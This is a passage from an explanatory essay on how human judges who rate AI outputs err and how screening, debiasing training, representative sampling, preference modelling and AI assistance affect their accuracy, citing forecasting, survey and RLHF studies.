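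For real events, Satopää and colleagues imagine adding up every signal, past or future, that bears on whether an event will happen. Call the total *Z*. The event happens if *Z* is above zero. A forecaster sees only some of the signals, along with some irrelevant ones, and forms an impression *R* of the total. Both are normally distributed, and the variance of *Z* is set at 1. Then

bias = E[*R*] − E[*Z*]

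information = Cov(*R*, *Z*)

noise = Var(*R*) − Cov(*R*, *Z*)

Information runs from 0 for a forecaster who knows nothing to 1 for one who knows everything. The forecaster reports the probability Φ(*R* / √(1 − information)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This probability is right if the forecaster's impression has no bias or noise, and the model assumes that forecasters believe theirs has none. If they knew about their bias and noise, they would correct for them, and nobody could estimate either from the forecasts.

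### What training, teamwork and selection changed

The Good Judgment Project competed in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. It randomly assigned some forecasters to a tutorial on probability that taught them to consider how often similar events happen, average several predictions, and watch for overconfidence and confirmation bias. It also randomly assigned some to teams whose members could debate each other's forecasts. At the end of each year, it gave the top 2% of forecasters the title "superforecaster" and let them work together the next year.

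Satopää and colleagues compared forecasts made 30 days before each question closed. Each comparison uses its own set of 87 to 191 questions, so estimates for the same group vary a little between rows.

| Comparison | Bias | Fall in size of bias (95% interval) | Information | Noise | Fall in noise (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals: untrained → trained | 0.46 → 0.45 | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.04) | 0.34 → 0.34 | 0.91 → 0.70 | 0.21 (0.13 to 0.29) |
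| Teams: untrained → trained | 0.42 → 0.40 | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.06) | 0.29 → 0.35 | 0.80 → 0.51 | 0.28 (0.14 to 0.45) |
| Untrained: individuals → teams | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.07 (0.01 to 0.13) | 0.21 → 0.32 | 1.07 → 0.74 | 0.33 (0.16 to 0.50) |
| Trained: individuals → teams | 0.42 → 0.31 | 0.11 (0.07 to 0.16) | 0.31 → 0.45 | 0.77 → 0.54 | 0.23 (0.13 to 0.33) |
| Trained teams → superforecasters | 0.22 → −0.09 | 0.11 (−0.26 to 0.35) | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.65 → 0.28 | 0.37 (0.21 to 0.55) |
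| Untrained individuals → superforecasters | 0.36 → −0.09 | 0.25 (−0.15 to 0.51) | 0.32 → 0.60 | 1.02 → 0.28 | 0.74 (0.54 to 0.95) |

The training tutorial left forecasters' bias almost unchanged, even though the project had designed it to reduce biases. It improved the Brier score of forecasters working alone from 0.21 to 0.19, almost entirely by reducing noise. Teamwork reduced both bias and noise, perhaps because the project had warned teams about groupthink and told them to question each other. Among trained forecasters, teamwork lowered the Brier score by 6.0% through reduced bias and by 8.1% through reduced noise. Superforecasters had the smallest estimated bias of any group, but the intervals for the improvement are wide and include zero.

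The superforecasters' results are also weak evidence about the effect of selection alone. They earned their places rather than being randomly assigned, so there is no randomised control group, and they then worked in elite teams with a reputation to defend. About ten days before questions closed, they were briefly more biased than ordinary trained teams, perhaps because of their status. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some were chasing first place by forecasting 0% while the event could still happen.

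"Bias" in these results means only a tendency to give change from the status quo too high or too low a probability. The researchers reworded every question so that "yes" meant such a change, and most groups gave it too high a probability. Overconfidence counts as noise in the model, although it is usually considered a systematic error. Some of the noise that the tutorial removed may therefore have been overconfidence, which the tutorial warned against.

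The model's noise can also include errors that forecasters share. Suppose everyone overrates the chance of one election upset and underrates the chance of another by the same amount. These errors cancel across the two questions, so they don't appear as bias, but averaging more forecasters wouldn't correct either forecast. Judges' shared liking for confident answers could also look like noise if it raised some scores and lowered others. The tournament therefore shows that judges can become more accurate, but not how much of the improvement would remain after averaging a large panel's judgments.

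### Screening with trusted answers

Researchers who use people to judge AI outputs seldom report much screening. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in which people evaluated long machine-written texts. Only 6% reported filtering out poor data, for example with attention checks, and 22% reported some quality-control procedure. Most of these procedures were meant to ensure consistency, for instance by keeping only items on which every judge agreed.

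Some teams test their judges against trusted answers. *Who's Asking?* (2025), a study of simulated questions to chatbots, required candidates to get all four qualification questions right. Two of the researchers wrote the questions. *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026) let people judge videos about a research paper only if they correctly answered seven of ten questions on the paper's background. A language model drafted the reference answers, the researchers checked them, and a language model marked the candidates' answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) removed annotators who repeatedly failed attention checks. It also compared its annotators' ratings with those of a more experienced team on 210 items and found an average accuracy of 91%.

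Short tests don't reliably distinguish stronger judges from weaker ones. Someone who knows 80% of the material has an 88% chance of passing a ten-question test that requires seven correct answers, but someone who knows 60% still has a 38% chance. A longer test would fix this, but not if it measures the wrong thing. Background questions detect ignorance and attention checks detect carelessness, but someone can pass both and still be swayed by a confident tone. Comparing judges with a more experienced team shows whether they have understood the guidelines, but not whether the guidelines are right.

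Selecting judges by screening tests may bring only limited gains, even when the tests' answer keys are sound. In *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, this kind of selection made teams modestly more accurate at a realistic face-matching task, and averaging several people's decisions improved accuracy further.

### Screening by agreement

A developer with no trusted answers to check judges against might keep the judges who agree most with their colleagues. This often works. *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (2019) found that people whose decisions resembled other people's were more accurate at diagnosing breast and skin cancer, forecasting world events and answering general knowledge questions.

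The reason is easy to see for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose one judge is right with probability *p*, another is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = (1 − *q*) + *p*(2*q* − 1)

Agreement between two judges rises with the first judge's accuracy, *p*, when the second judge's accuracy, *q*, is above one half, because 2*q* − 1 is then positive. If the second judge is usually wrong, agreement falls as *p* rises, so on items where most judges share an error, the best judges agree with their colleagues less than other judges do.

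Suppose ten judges each mark 100 answers as right or wrong. Eighty answers are ordinary, and twenty are wrong but sound confident. Eight typical judges tend to be misled by the confident tone, while the other two resist it but are slightly worse on ordinary answers. The majority verdict is correct on every ordinary answer and wrong on every confident one.

| Judge | Correct on 80 ordinary answers | Correct on 20 confident answers | Correct overall | Agreement with majority |
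|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical (eight judges) | 72 | 4 | 76% | 88% |
| Resistant (two judges) | 68 | 18 | 86% | 70% |

A developer who drops every judge below 75% agreement loses the two best ones. Average accuracy falls from 78% to 76%, but the panel looks better because the remaining judges agree with each other more. Repeating the filter with each new batch of judges would keep removing anyone who avoids the error.

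Testing judges against trusted answers helps identify the resistant ones only if the test includes enough misleading cases. On a test of ordinary answers, typical judges would score 90% and those who resist being misled would score 85%. If half the test consisted of confident wrong answers, typical judges would score 55% and resistant ones about 88%. A developer who has found an error that judges share, for example by changing one feature of an output at a time, can use it to build such a test.

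### Screening by consistency

People who give very different ratings to the same output can't be accurate both times, so removing them seems safe. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* shows that it can also change what a panel concludes. The researchers used *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 people in the United States rated the harmfulness of English prompts from 0 to 100. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each judge

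inconsistency = variance of ratings within a theme ÷ variance expected from the same number of that judge's ratings picked at random

The more consistent half of the judges rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. The correlation between a judge's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Removing inconsistent judges therefore makes the panel stricter as well as less noisy.

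The researchers then repeatedly drew panels of five judges and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful. They report that removing highly inconsistent judges flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but this figure seems to combine two counts from their appendix. Of the 150 prompts, 17 flipped when only the more consistent half of the judges voted, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did. Removing the less consistent half therefore flips about 11% of verdicts. Removing half the judges at random would probably flip some verdicts too, but the appendix doesn't include this comparison.

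The measure also probably doesn't always identify unreliable judges, because it compares ratings of different prompts. A judge who rates a mild prompt about animal cruelty 40 and a graphic one 90 has more variance within that theme than a judge who rates both 95. The filter could therefore remove judges who distinguish carefully between cases. Judges who rate a whole theme near 100 also have little room to vary, which might partly explain the link between consistency and strictness. Even if the strict judges are more reliable, the data don't show that they are right. The researchers accept that consistency doesn't guarantee validity, and say that nobody has yet shown whether this filtering improves a reward model.

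Repeating identical items is a cleaner check of a judge's consistency. The researchers suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each judge's items, with at least 20 others in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per judge. Repeating 5% of the items on a $5,000 job would add $250. Repeats catch judges who answer more or less at random, but not those who consistently read "helpful" as "informative" when the developer meant something else.

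Demographic, political and psychological variables explained almost none of the differences in judges' consistency, so there is no obvious way to predict who will be inconsistent. Inconsistency also varied smoothly across the group, with no separate cluster of inconsistent judges to remove.

### Reasoning tests, expertise and attitudes

In *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025) screened judges with a 20-question test of rational thinking. The participants then marked GPT-4's answers to similar questions as right or wrong, and later marked them again. High scorers repeated 92% of their verdicts and low scorers 45%, which is no better than chance. High scorers disagreed with an expert's labels 8% of the time, and low scorers 34%.

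These are large differences, but the experiment had only ten participants, and the expert was a single doctoral student. The screening test also closely resembled the task, so the results provide little evidence about transfer to other tasks. Alsagheer and colleagues call the rate of disagreement with the expert "bias deviation", but this rate doesn't separate bias from noise. A judge who makes random mistakes on a third of the answers gets the same score as one who falls for the same trick on a third of them.

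Expertise is a more common criterion. In the survey by Mei and colleagues, half of the papers that described their judges used people they called experts, and 13% used their own authors. Authors may know the subject well, but they may also want a particular system to win. Irving and Askell caution that knowing a subject may be quite different from judging a debate well, and mention evidence that expert political forecasters can do worse than non-experts. One clinician found only 34% of the recorded errors in medical solutions, which is another reason to test experts before relying on them.

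Attitudes to AI can affect the direction of a judge's errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked labels that an AI system had suggested. Those with negative attitudes to AI changed more labels, including more that were already right, while those with favourable attitudes left more mistakes uncorrected. Among annotators who answered the questions about attitudes, the more negative half was more accurate overall. But more than half of the annotators didn't answer, and those who did may be unusual. Still, a panel of AI enthusiasts could share a tendency to approve, which a developer could check for and offset by recruiting some skeptics.

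### Debiasing training

Trials that measure particular biases are better evidence on training than the tournament. In *Debiasing Decisions*, playing one educational computer game or watching one video produced lasting reductions in six biases that matter in intelligence analysis. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) combined 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants in total. The reviewers' summary for general readers, *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, concludes that training works, and that games work better than lectures, but that confirmation bias "won't budge".

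That exception matters for debate, where Irving and Askell worry that a judge with strong confirmation bias will accept misleading evidence and then reject the explanation of why it is misleading. If training can't reduce this bias, a debater can keep exploiting it.

Few trials have tested whether the benefits of bias training carry over to new tasks. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) found only 12 studies that measured the effects of training at least two weeks later. Only one of them tested transfer to a different context, and it found some transfer. Retesting people later on similar puzzles can show that they remember the lesson, but not that they will apply it when nobody has told them which bias to look for.

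A field experiment with 290 graduate students came closer to this. The students took a single training session before or after solving a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. They didn't know that the case tested for confirmation bias. Those who had already taken the training were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution, and their written analyses suggest they were less one-sided in looking for supporting evidence. The course schedule, not random assignment, determined who trained first, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But the result suggests that training can sometimes reduce confirmation bias outside the classroom exercise, despite the discouraging average across trials.

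Even a partial reduction in a shared bias would help a large panel more than adding many judges. But the reduction might not last once a developer started training an AI system on the panel's verdicts. Debiasing courses teach people about known biases, while training favours whatever still sways the judges, including tricks that no course covers. The trials tested people on fixed problems, which don't adapt to the people solving them. A developer would need to test trained judges again on outputs from systems trained to persuade them.

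### What calibrating judges means

Researchers often say they "calibrate" their judges, but they use the word to mean several different things. In forecasting, it means that stated confidence matches the rate of being right, so a judge who is 80% sure is right 80% of the time. This is useful if a developer weights verdicts by confidence, but a calibrated judge isn't necessarily accurate. For example, if a set of biased coins lands heads 25% of the time overall, a forecaster who can't tell the coins apart and always gives a 25% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated.

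Mei and colleagues trained five members of their team to agree before they coded 284 papers. Over three weeks, everyone coded the same ten papers, discussed the differences with the two lead researchers, and then coded five more. They began the main work once everyone had reached 73% agreement. This kind of training reduces differences in how people understand the instructions, which are mostly noise. It can also spread the lead researchers' misunderstandings to everyone else, turning one person's bias into a shared error.

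*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends "calibration tasks" and regular audits to deal with annotator drift, a gradual change in how people label. If all the judges drift the same way, for example by becoming more lenient as they get used to a model's style, comparing their labels with each other won't reveal it. Having them relabel old items would reveal the change, but checking whether they had become less accurate would require trusted answers.

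## Sampling judges who represent a population

Screening and training are meant to make individual judges more accurate, while sampling determines whose judgments the developer collects. Sampling matters most for questions of value, where the developer wants to know the view of some population and an unrepresentative panel introduces systematic error.

Suppose a population consists of two equal groups. On average, group A gives an answer 80 points out of 100 and group B gives it 40, so the population's average is 60. On a panel with 90% of its members from group A, the average rating is 76. Recruiting more judges in the same way won't remove this 16-point error, but weighting the ratings will. The developer multiplies each rating by the population share of the judge's group divided by that group's share of the panel, which is 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for group A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for group B.

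| | Group A | Group B | Panel, 90% group A | Same panel, weighted | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared error | 80 | 40 | 76 | 60 | 60 |
| Both groups overrate by 10 | 90 | 50 | 86 | 70 | 60 |

In the second row, a confident tone makes everyone rate the answer 10 points higher than they would on reflection. Weighting removes the error caused by the panel's make-up, but not the 10 points caused by the tone.

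On a factual question, a representative panel helps only if the groups err differently. Errors in opposite directions cancel, but if group A overrates a proof by 20 points and group B is right, an even mixture is still 10 points off. The developer would do better to use group B alone. Trusted answers can show which group is more accurate. Without them, a mixed panel mainly protects against picking the worse group.

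### Recruiting and weighting

The developer first has to say which population the panel should represent, such as all adults in a country or all users of a product. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) wanted the public to write the principles for a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic. They recruited 1,002 people who matched the US adult population on age, gender, income and geography, but not on race, because the survey company's system didn't allow it. They also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, since a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. A March 2023 survey had found that 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it, and Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much. But it may have excluded many people, who could well want different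 things from a chatbot.

Recruiters usually fill quotas, accepting volunteers until each group has enough members. This balances only the traits that have quotas, and sometimes it doesn't fully balance even those. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) bought "representative" British and American samples from Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. The samples were supposed to match the census on age, ethnicity and gender, but they were somewhat skewed, and the researchers could only partly correct for this. Drawing people at random from the whole population is harder, but it also balances traits that nobody thought to set a quota for, provided that most of the people drawn agree to take part.

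Weighting is the last step. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) uses the same weights as the example above, but applies them by copying labels from judges in under-represented groups, so that each group's share of the dataset matches its share of the population.

Weighting the judges reduces systematic error but increases random error. If a panel of *n* judges has weights with a mean of 1 and a variance of *v*, its average is roughly as precise as that of *n*/(1 + *v*) judges with equal weights. In a panel of 100 with 90 people from group A, the variance of the weights is about 1.78, so the average is only as precise as that of about 36 equally weighted judges.

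Weighting also assumes that the group B members on the panel resemble the rest of group B. Those ten people now represent half the population. If they are unusually keen on AI and rate the answer 55 when group B as a whole would rate it 40, the weighted average is 67.5 instead of 60.

### Why a bigger sample does not help

A developer might hope that a very large number of ratings would make up for poor sampling. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows why it doesn't. For a population of *N* people and a sample of *n*,

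sample average − population average = *ρ* × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × *σ*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of views in the population, and *ρ* is the correlation, across the population, between a person's view and whether that person is in the sample. Meng calls *ρ* the data defect correlation.

The formula is an identity. Let *R* be 1 for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else, and let *X* be a person's view. The sample average is the population average of *RX* divided by the population average of *R*, so its error is Cov(*R*, *X*) divided by the average of *R*. That average is the sampled fraction *f* = *n*/*N*, and the standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). The covariance is therefore *ρ* × *σ* × √(*f*(1 − *f*)), where *ρ* is the correlation between *R* and *X* and *σ* is the standard deviation of *X*. Dividing by *f* gives an error of *ρ* × *σ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*).

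In a random sample, the correlation *ρ* is typically about 1/√*N*, small enough to cancel the effect of the population size *N*. When people decide for themselves whether to take part, nothing ensures that *ρ* is that small. The sample is then about as accurate as a random sample of *f*/((1 − *f*)*ρ*²) people. If *ρ* is only 0.05, answers from half of all eligible American voters (*f* = 0.5), or about 115 million people, are no more accurate than answers from a random sample of 400.

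Meng estimated from a large survey of the 2016 US presidential election that *ρ* was about −0.005 for saying one would vote for Donald Trump, meaning that his supporters were very slightly less likely to be recorded as such. If 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, had answered, the error would have been about 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points, which is typical of a random sample of 400. The usual margin of error, about 0.06 points, would have greatly understated this error.

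Researchers can't estimate *ρ* from the sample alone, because it includes only people who took part. They need an outside benchmark, such as the official count of COVID-19 vaccinations. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared that count with three surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a first dose.

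| Survey | Typical number of responses | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

In April 2021, the 250,000 weekly responses to the Facebook survey were only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people. The small Axios-Ipsos survey had much wider margins of error, which contained the official figure in ten of eleven waves.

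Weighting didn't correct the large surveys' errors. The Facebook survey didn't weight by education or race, and people without a college degree remained badly under-represented. The Household Pulse weighted by both, but still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May. To see how much the weights mattered, Bradley and colleagues reweighted one wave of the Axios-Ipsos survey using only age and gender, as the Facebook survey mostly did. The reweighted survey overestimated vaccination by 2 points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey, so most of the difference seems to come from recruitment. Ipsos had recruited its panel by post from a random sample of addresses, and gave tablets and internet access to people who had none. A small sample doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since two of three other small online surveys also missed the official figure.

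A reply to this study, *Big data, big problems* (2021), objects that the framework accounts only for sampling bias and not for other survey errors. The objection is fair for the vaccine figures, because the surveys worded their questions differently. The two large surveys asked people directly whether they had been vaccinated, while Axios-Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had, with "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of the answers. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of *ρ* includes any effect of question wording. Some of the 17 points may therefore come from wording rather than from who responded, although wording seems unlikely to explain most of them.

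A company that collects millions of thumbs-up clicks from whichever users choose to click has much the same problem as the Facebook survey. And it has no official count of what the population thinks to compare the clicks with, so it may never discover the error.

### What varied panels have found

For the PRISM dataset, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies on a sliding scale. To simulate a small panel choosing a model for everyone, the researchers repeatedly drew a panel, picked the model it rated highest on average, and checked how well that model suited various parts of the population.

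In the American sample, panels of 100 men served the population less well than representative panels of 100. Panels of 100 white people seemed to serve the population as a whole slightly better than representative panels did, but left non-white people worse off. This may be because a more uniform panel makes a less noisy choice and white people's ratings dominate the population average. Small panels of any kind were also unreliable. With 100 randomly chosen people, the scores of the top ten models were almost evenly spread.

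Petrova, Gordon and Blindow ran a much larger comparison in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026). They had 23,404 people in Britain and the United States compare 28 models in pairs, and weighted the results to census data. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came second among British people under 35 but tenth among those aged 55 and over, so testing it only on young volunteers would have overestimated its general appeal.

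Participants chose their own topics, though, so some of the age gap may reflect what older and younger people ask about. In the PRISM data, older people talked more about elections and travel, and the ranking of models depended heavily on the type of conversation. Many of the lower-ranked models were also statistically indistinguishable, so small differences could move them several places. The researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and has an interest in showing that carefully sampled panels matter.

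These studies show that different panels prefer different models. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested whether a representative panel also changes a model trained on its preferences. They used sortition, the kind of lottery that selects members of citizens' assemblies, to draw a panel of 145 people from the PRISM participants. The panel matched US adults on seven attributes, including religion, education and age, to within 10% of each target share. They trained small models on this panel's preferences alone, on everyone's preferences weighted by each person's chance of winning a seat, and on everyone's preferences unweighted. They then judged the models by 75 principles that Huang and colleagues had gathered from the American public. The panel's model came first under all six ranking methods, and the weighted model always beat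 the unweighted one.

Sana and colleagues conclude that it is better to make the panel representative when collecting preferences than to correct for an unrepresentative one afterwards. The experiment doesn't really test this, because the panel's preferences came from the same existing dataset as everyone else's. They prove that the weighted training objective equals the average objective over all the panels the lottery could draw, but they drew only one panel for the main experiments, so that panel's advantage over weighting might be luck. The "American" panel also included people from several countries, because the quotas covered demographics but not where people lived. A religious, married 60-year-old in another country may fill the right quota and still have quite different views from an American one. The evidence that weighting is better than no weighting is more persuasive, because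 the gain was consistent.

### From public votes to a constitution

Huang and colleagues asked participants for rules instead of ratings. People voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after moderation. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution, a list of written principles, and trained a model to prefer responses that fit it. They trained a second model the same way on Anthropic's constitution.

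To stop the larger group from deciding everything, they sorted participants by voting pattern into two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other, and scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. If 86% of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74, just above the eventual cut-off of 0.723. If 99% of the larger group and 68% of the smaller one agree, the statement scores 0.67 and is excluded, even though more people support it overall (88%).

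About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The public model showed less social bias than Anthropic's on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did equally well at mathematics and language. However, its answers to opinion-poll questions were 2 to 3 points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. The public had asked for an impartial chatbot, which is different from one that shares the public's opinions. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

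*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule, since the principles that most participants choose govern everyone. Multiplying the groups' scores partly answers this objection, but it protects only groups large and distinct enough to show up in the voting patterns. A minority of 3% within one of the two groups can reject a statement unanimously and barely change its score.

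### What one score leaves out

If half the population rates an answer 80 and the other half rates it 40, its average is 60, the same as that of an answer everyone rates 60. So a developer who keeps only the average cannot tell a divisive answer from a mediocre one, even with a perfectly representative panel.

The DICES dataset preserves such disagreements. For its main part, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 Americans rate the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, and kept the ratings of 104 after removing people who had rushed or given every conversation the same label. Most safety datasets have three to five ratings per conversation. The crowd's majority verdict differed from an expert's on 34% of conversations, usually because the expert saw a danger that the crowd didn't (30% of all conversations, compared with 4% for the reverse). This gap is systematic,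 whether the crowd was missing dangers or the experts were too cautious.

Aroyo and colleagues recruited roughly equal numbers from each ethnic group so that they could compare the groups. Only 25 of the 104 raters (24%) were white, compared with about 60% of American adults. The ratings would therefore need to be weighted before their average could estimate American opinion. The researchers also concede that they can't yet reliably separate sincere disagreement from careless rating.

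Training usually discards disagreement in a less obvious way than averaging. The standard reward model gives each response *a* a single score *u*(*a*) and assumes that

probability of preferring *a* to *b* = e^*u*(*a*) / (e^*u*(*a*) + e^*u*(*b*))

This assumes that all judges share one set of preferences and differ only by chance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that ignoring their differences can move the trained model away from the preferences of the population it is meant to serve. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed that when judges do differ, the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda count, given unlimited data and every pair compared equally often. A response's Borda count is its average probability of being preferred to the other responses, and the voting rule of the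 same name ranks candidates in the same way.

Suppose 60% of judges rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model puts B first, although most judges prefer A to B. Without answer C in the data, it would put A first. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developer included. Judges also have a reason to lie. If the 60% who prefer A to B pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40% and the model puts A first.

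The Borda count also doesn't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college and asks its users whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are well off and would each lose 1 point of benefit from hearing about it, while the other 20% would each gain 20. Mentioning the grant is worth 3.2 points per user on average, but the comparisons favor omitting it 80 to 20, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. A representative panel might not fix this. If 60% of the target population is well off, weighting changes the vote to 60 to 40, and the chatbot still leaves out the grant.

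Averaging does no harm when judges' deviations from the average view are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Under mild conditions, the reward model then ranks responses by average benefit. Ordinary random slips fit this description, but it fails when a response matters enormously to one group and hardly at all to another. In general, no method can recover average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are, because a comparison doesn't record the strength of a preference. Ratings on a scale, like those in PRISM, do record it, but one person may give an 80 where another with an equally strong preference gives a 60. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that giving more weight to strong preferences could be dangerous, because it favours people with the most extreme ones.

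"Distributional Preference Learning" (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) proposes learning a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score, so that a wide distribution shows that judges disagree about the response. To test this, the researchers combined comparisons from people told to pick the more helpful response and people told to pick the more harmless one, without telling the model which were which. The share of variation that the model could attribute to the responses was 0.53 when it was trained on the combined data, compared with 0.89 and 0.77 when it was trained on each set separately. They then tried prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25% of cases. One version of the new model did so in 13% when they used the low end of each response's distribution as its score, and its accuracy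 at judging helpfulness was only slightly lower. The disagreement in this test came from different instructions, so it remains unclear how well the method detects disagreement between social groups.

Another approach is to model each judge separately. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a system to predict how each person in a dataset would rate a new online comment for toxicity. A moderator then decides who should sit on a jury, for example six men and six women, split evenly between four ethnic groups. The system repeatedly fills the seats with matching people from the dataset, predicts their ratings and combines them into a verdict. It also shows which jurors would dissent. When 18 moderators of online communities put together their own juries, they gave non-white people 2.9 times as many seats as their share of the dataset would have given them, and this changed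 the verdict on 14% of comments. The system predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier. But the jurors are still simulated, and an error in predicting one group's views would introduce a new systematic error.

### Which population should count

All of these methods require first choosing which population the judges should represent, and even perfect sampling can't correct a wrong choice. The Pell Grant example gives different results for the chatbot's current customers, all college applicants, and all taxpayers. A moderator deciding whether a comment is racist might want the views of the general public, or mainly those of the people it targets. In the PRISM data, one model ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, while another ranked seven places lower among those from Asia.

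Gordon and colleagues reply that developers already make this choice, usually without noticing, when they hire whoever is available and take the majority's label. Choosing a jury openly at least lets other people see the choice and argue with it. Gordon and colleagues add that this is progress when the person choosing is well-intentioned. That condition is important because someone could equally well pick a jury to get the verdict they want.

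Another reply is that the process was fair. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that people who disagree about principles may still accept the outcome of a process that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage. All of their participants could propose statements and vote on them. But the process was fair only to the people invited. People outside the United States also use American chatbots, and Huang and colleagues say their constitution probably doesn't reflect what other populations want.

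Developers could also avoid imposing one population's view by adapting models to individuals or groups. The PRISM data partly support this, since even the most popular model was American participants' first choice no more than 45% of the time. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) argues that models must first be able to represent varied preferences, which existing ways of collecting data sometimes fail to capture, but it does not recommend that models follow every preference. Kirk and colleagues explain that models should not do so because people may want things that harm them, such as a chatbot that pretends to be human, or things that affect others, such as a chatbot that takes their side in a political debate. Someone still has to set the limits, which again raises the question of whose views should count.

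Developers can at least check how often the choice of population changes the verdict by computing it for several plausible populations. The moderators' juries left 86% of verdicts unchanged, so a dispute about who should sit on them would have concerned the other 14% of comments.

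## Giving judges AI help and better evidence

Even a representative panel can misjudge a proof or a medical claim if nobody on it knows enough to check it. Developers can help by giving judges evidence they can check themselves, and AI systems that answer their questions, point out flaws or argue against each other. Each kind of help is meant to reduce one kind of human error but can introduce another.

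| Form of help | Error it targets | Error it can add |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant to question | Not knowing the relevant facts | Deferring to a confident wrong answer |
| A critique listing possible flaws | Overlooking a flaw | Believing a false objection, or assuming that there are no other flaws |
| Arguments for both answers | Considering only one answer | Treating a settled question as open |
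| Debate | Believing a one-sided case | Voting for the better speaker |
| Verified quotes | Believing invented evidence | Trusting a real quote that misleads out of context |
| Judging after the consequences | Predicting the consequences wrongly | Mistaking luck for quality |

The main worry is automation bias, psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's answer and pay too little attention to evidence against it. When every judge consults the same model, this bias also leads them to make the same errors. If nine judges are each right 73% of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is right about 93% of the time. If all nine copy an assistant that is right 75% of the time, each judge becomes slightly more accurate, but the majority verdict is right only 75% of the time.

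### Measuring over-trust

An average improvement can hide this problem. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about work at Google DeepMind, Bridgers (2024) described an AI fact-checker that searches the web and writes a report for people who rate the accuracy of chatbot answers. The fact-checker was better at checking facts than the raters but worse than experts. Her team compared the raters' accuracy with and without it, separately for cases where it was right and cases where it was wrong.

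The split matters because an assistant can raise raters' overall accuracy while lowering their accuracy on the cases it gets wrong. In a hypothetical example, raters are right 70% of the time on their own, and the assistant is right 80% of the time. With its help, they are right in 90% of the cases where it is right and 30% of the cases where it is wrong. Their overall accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, but their accuracy on the assistant's mistakes falls from 70% to 30%. Bridgers calls a fall like this a sign of over-trust. The raters also show some under-trust, since they reject a tenth of the assistant's correct verdicts.

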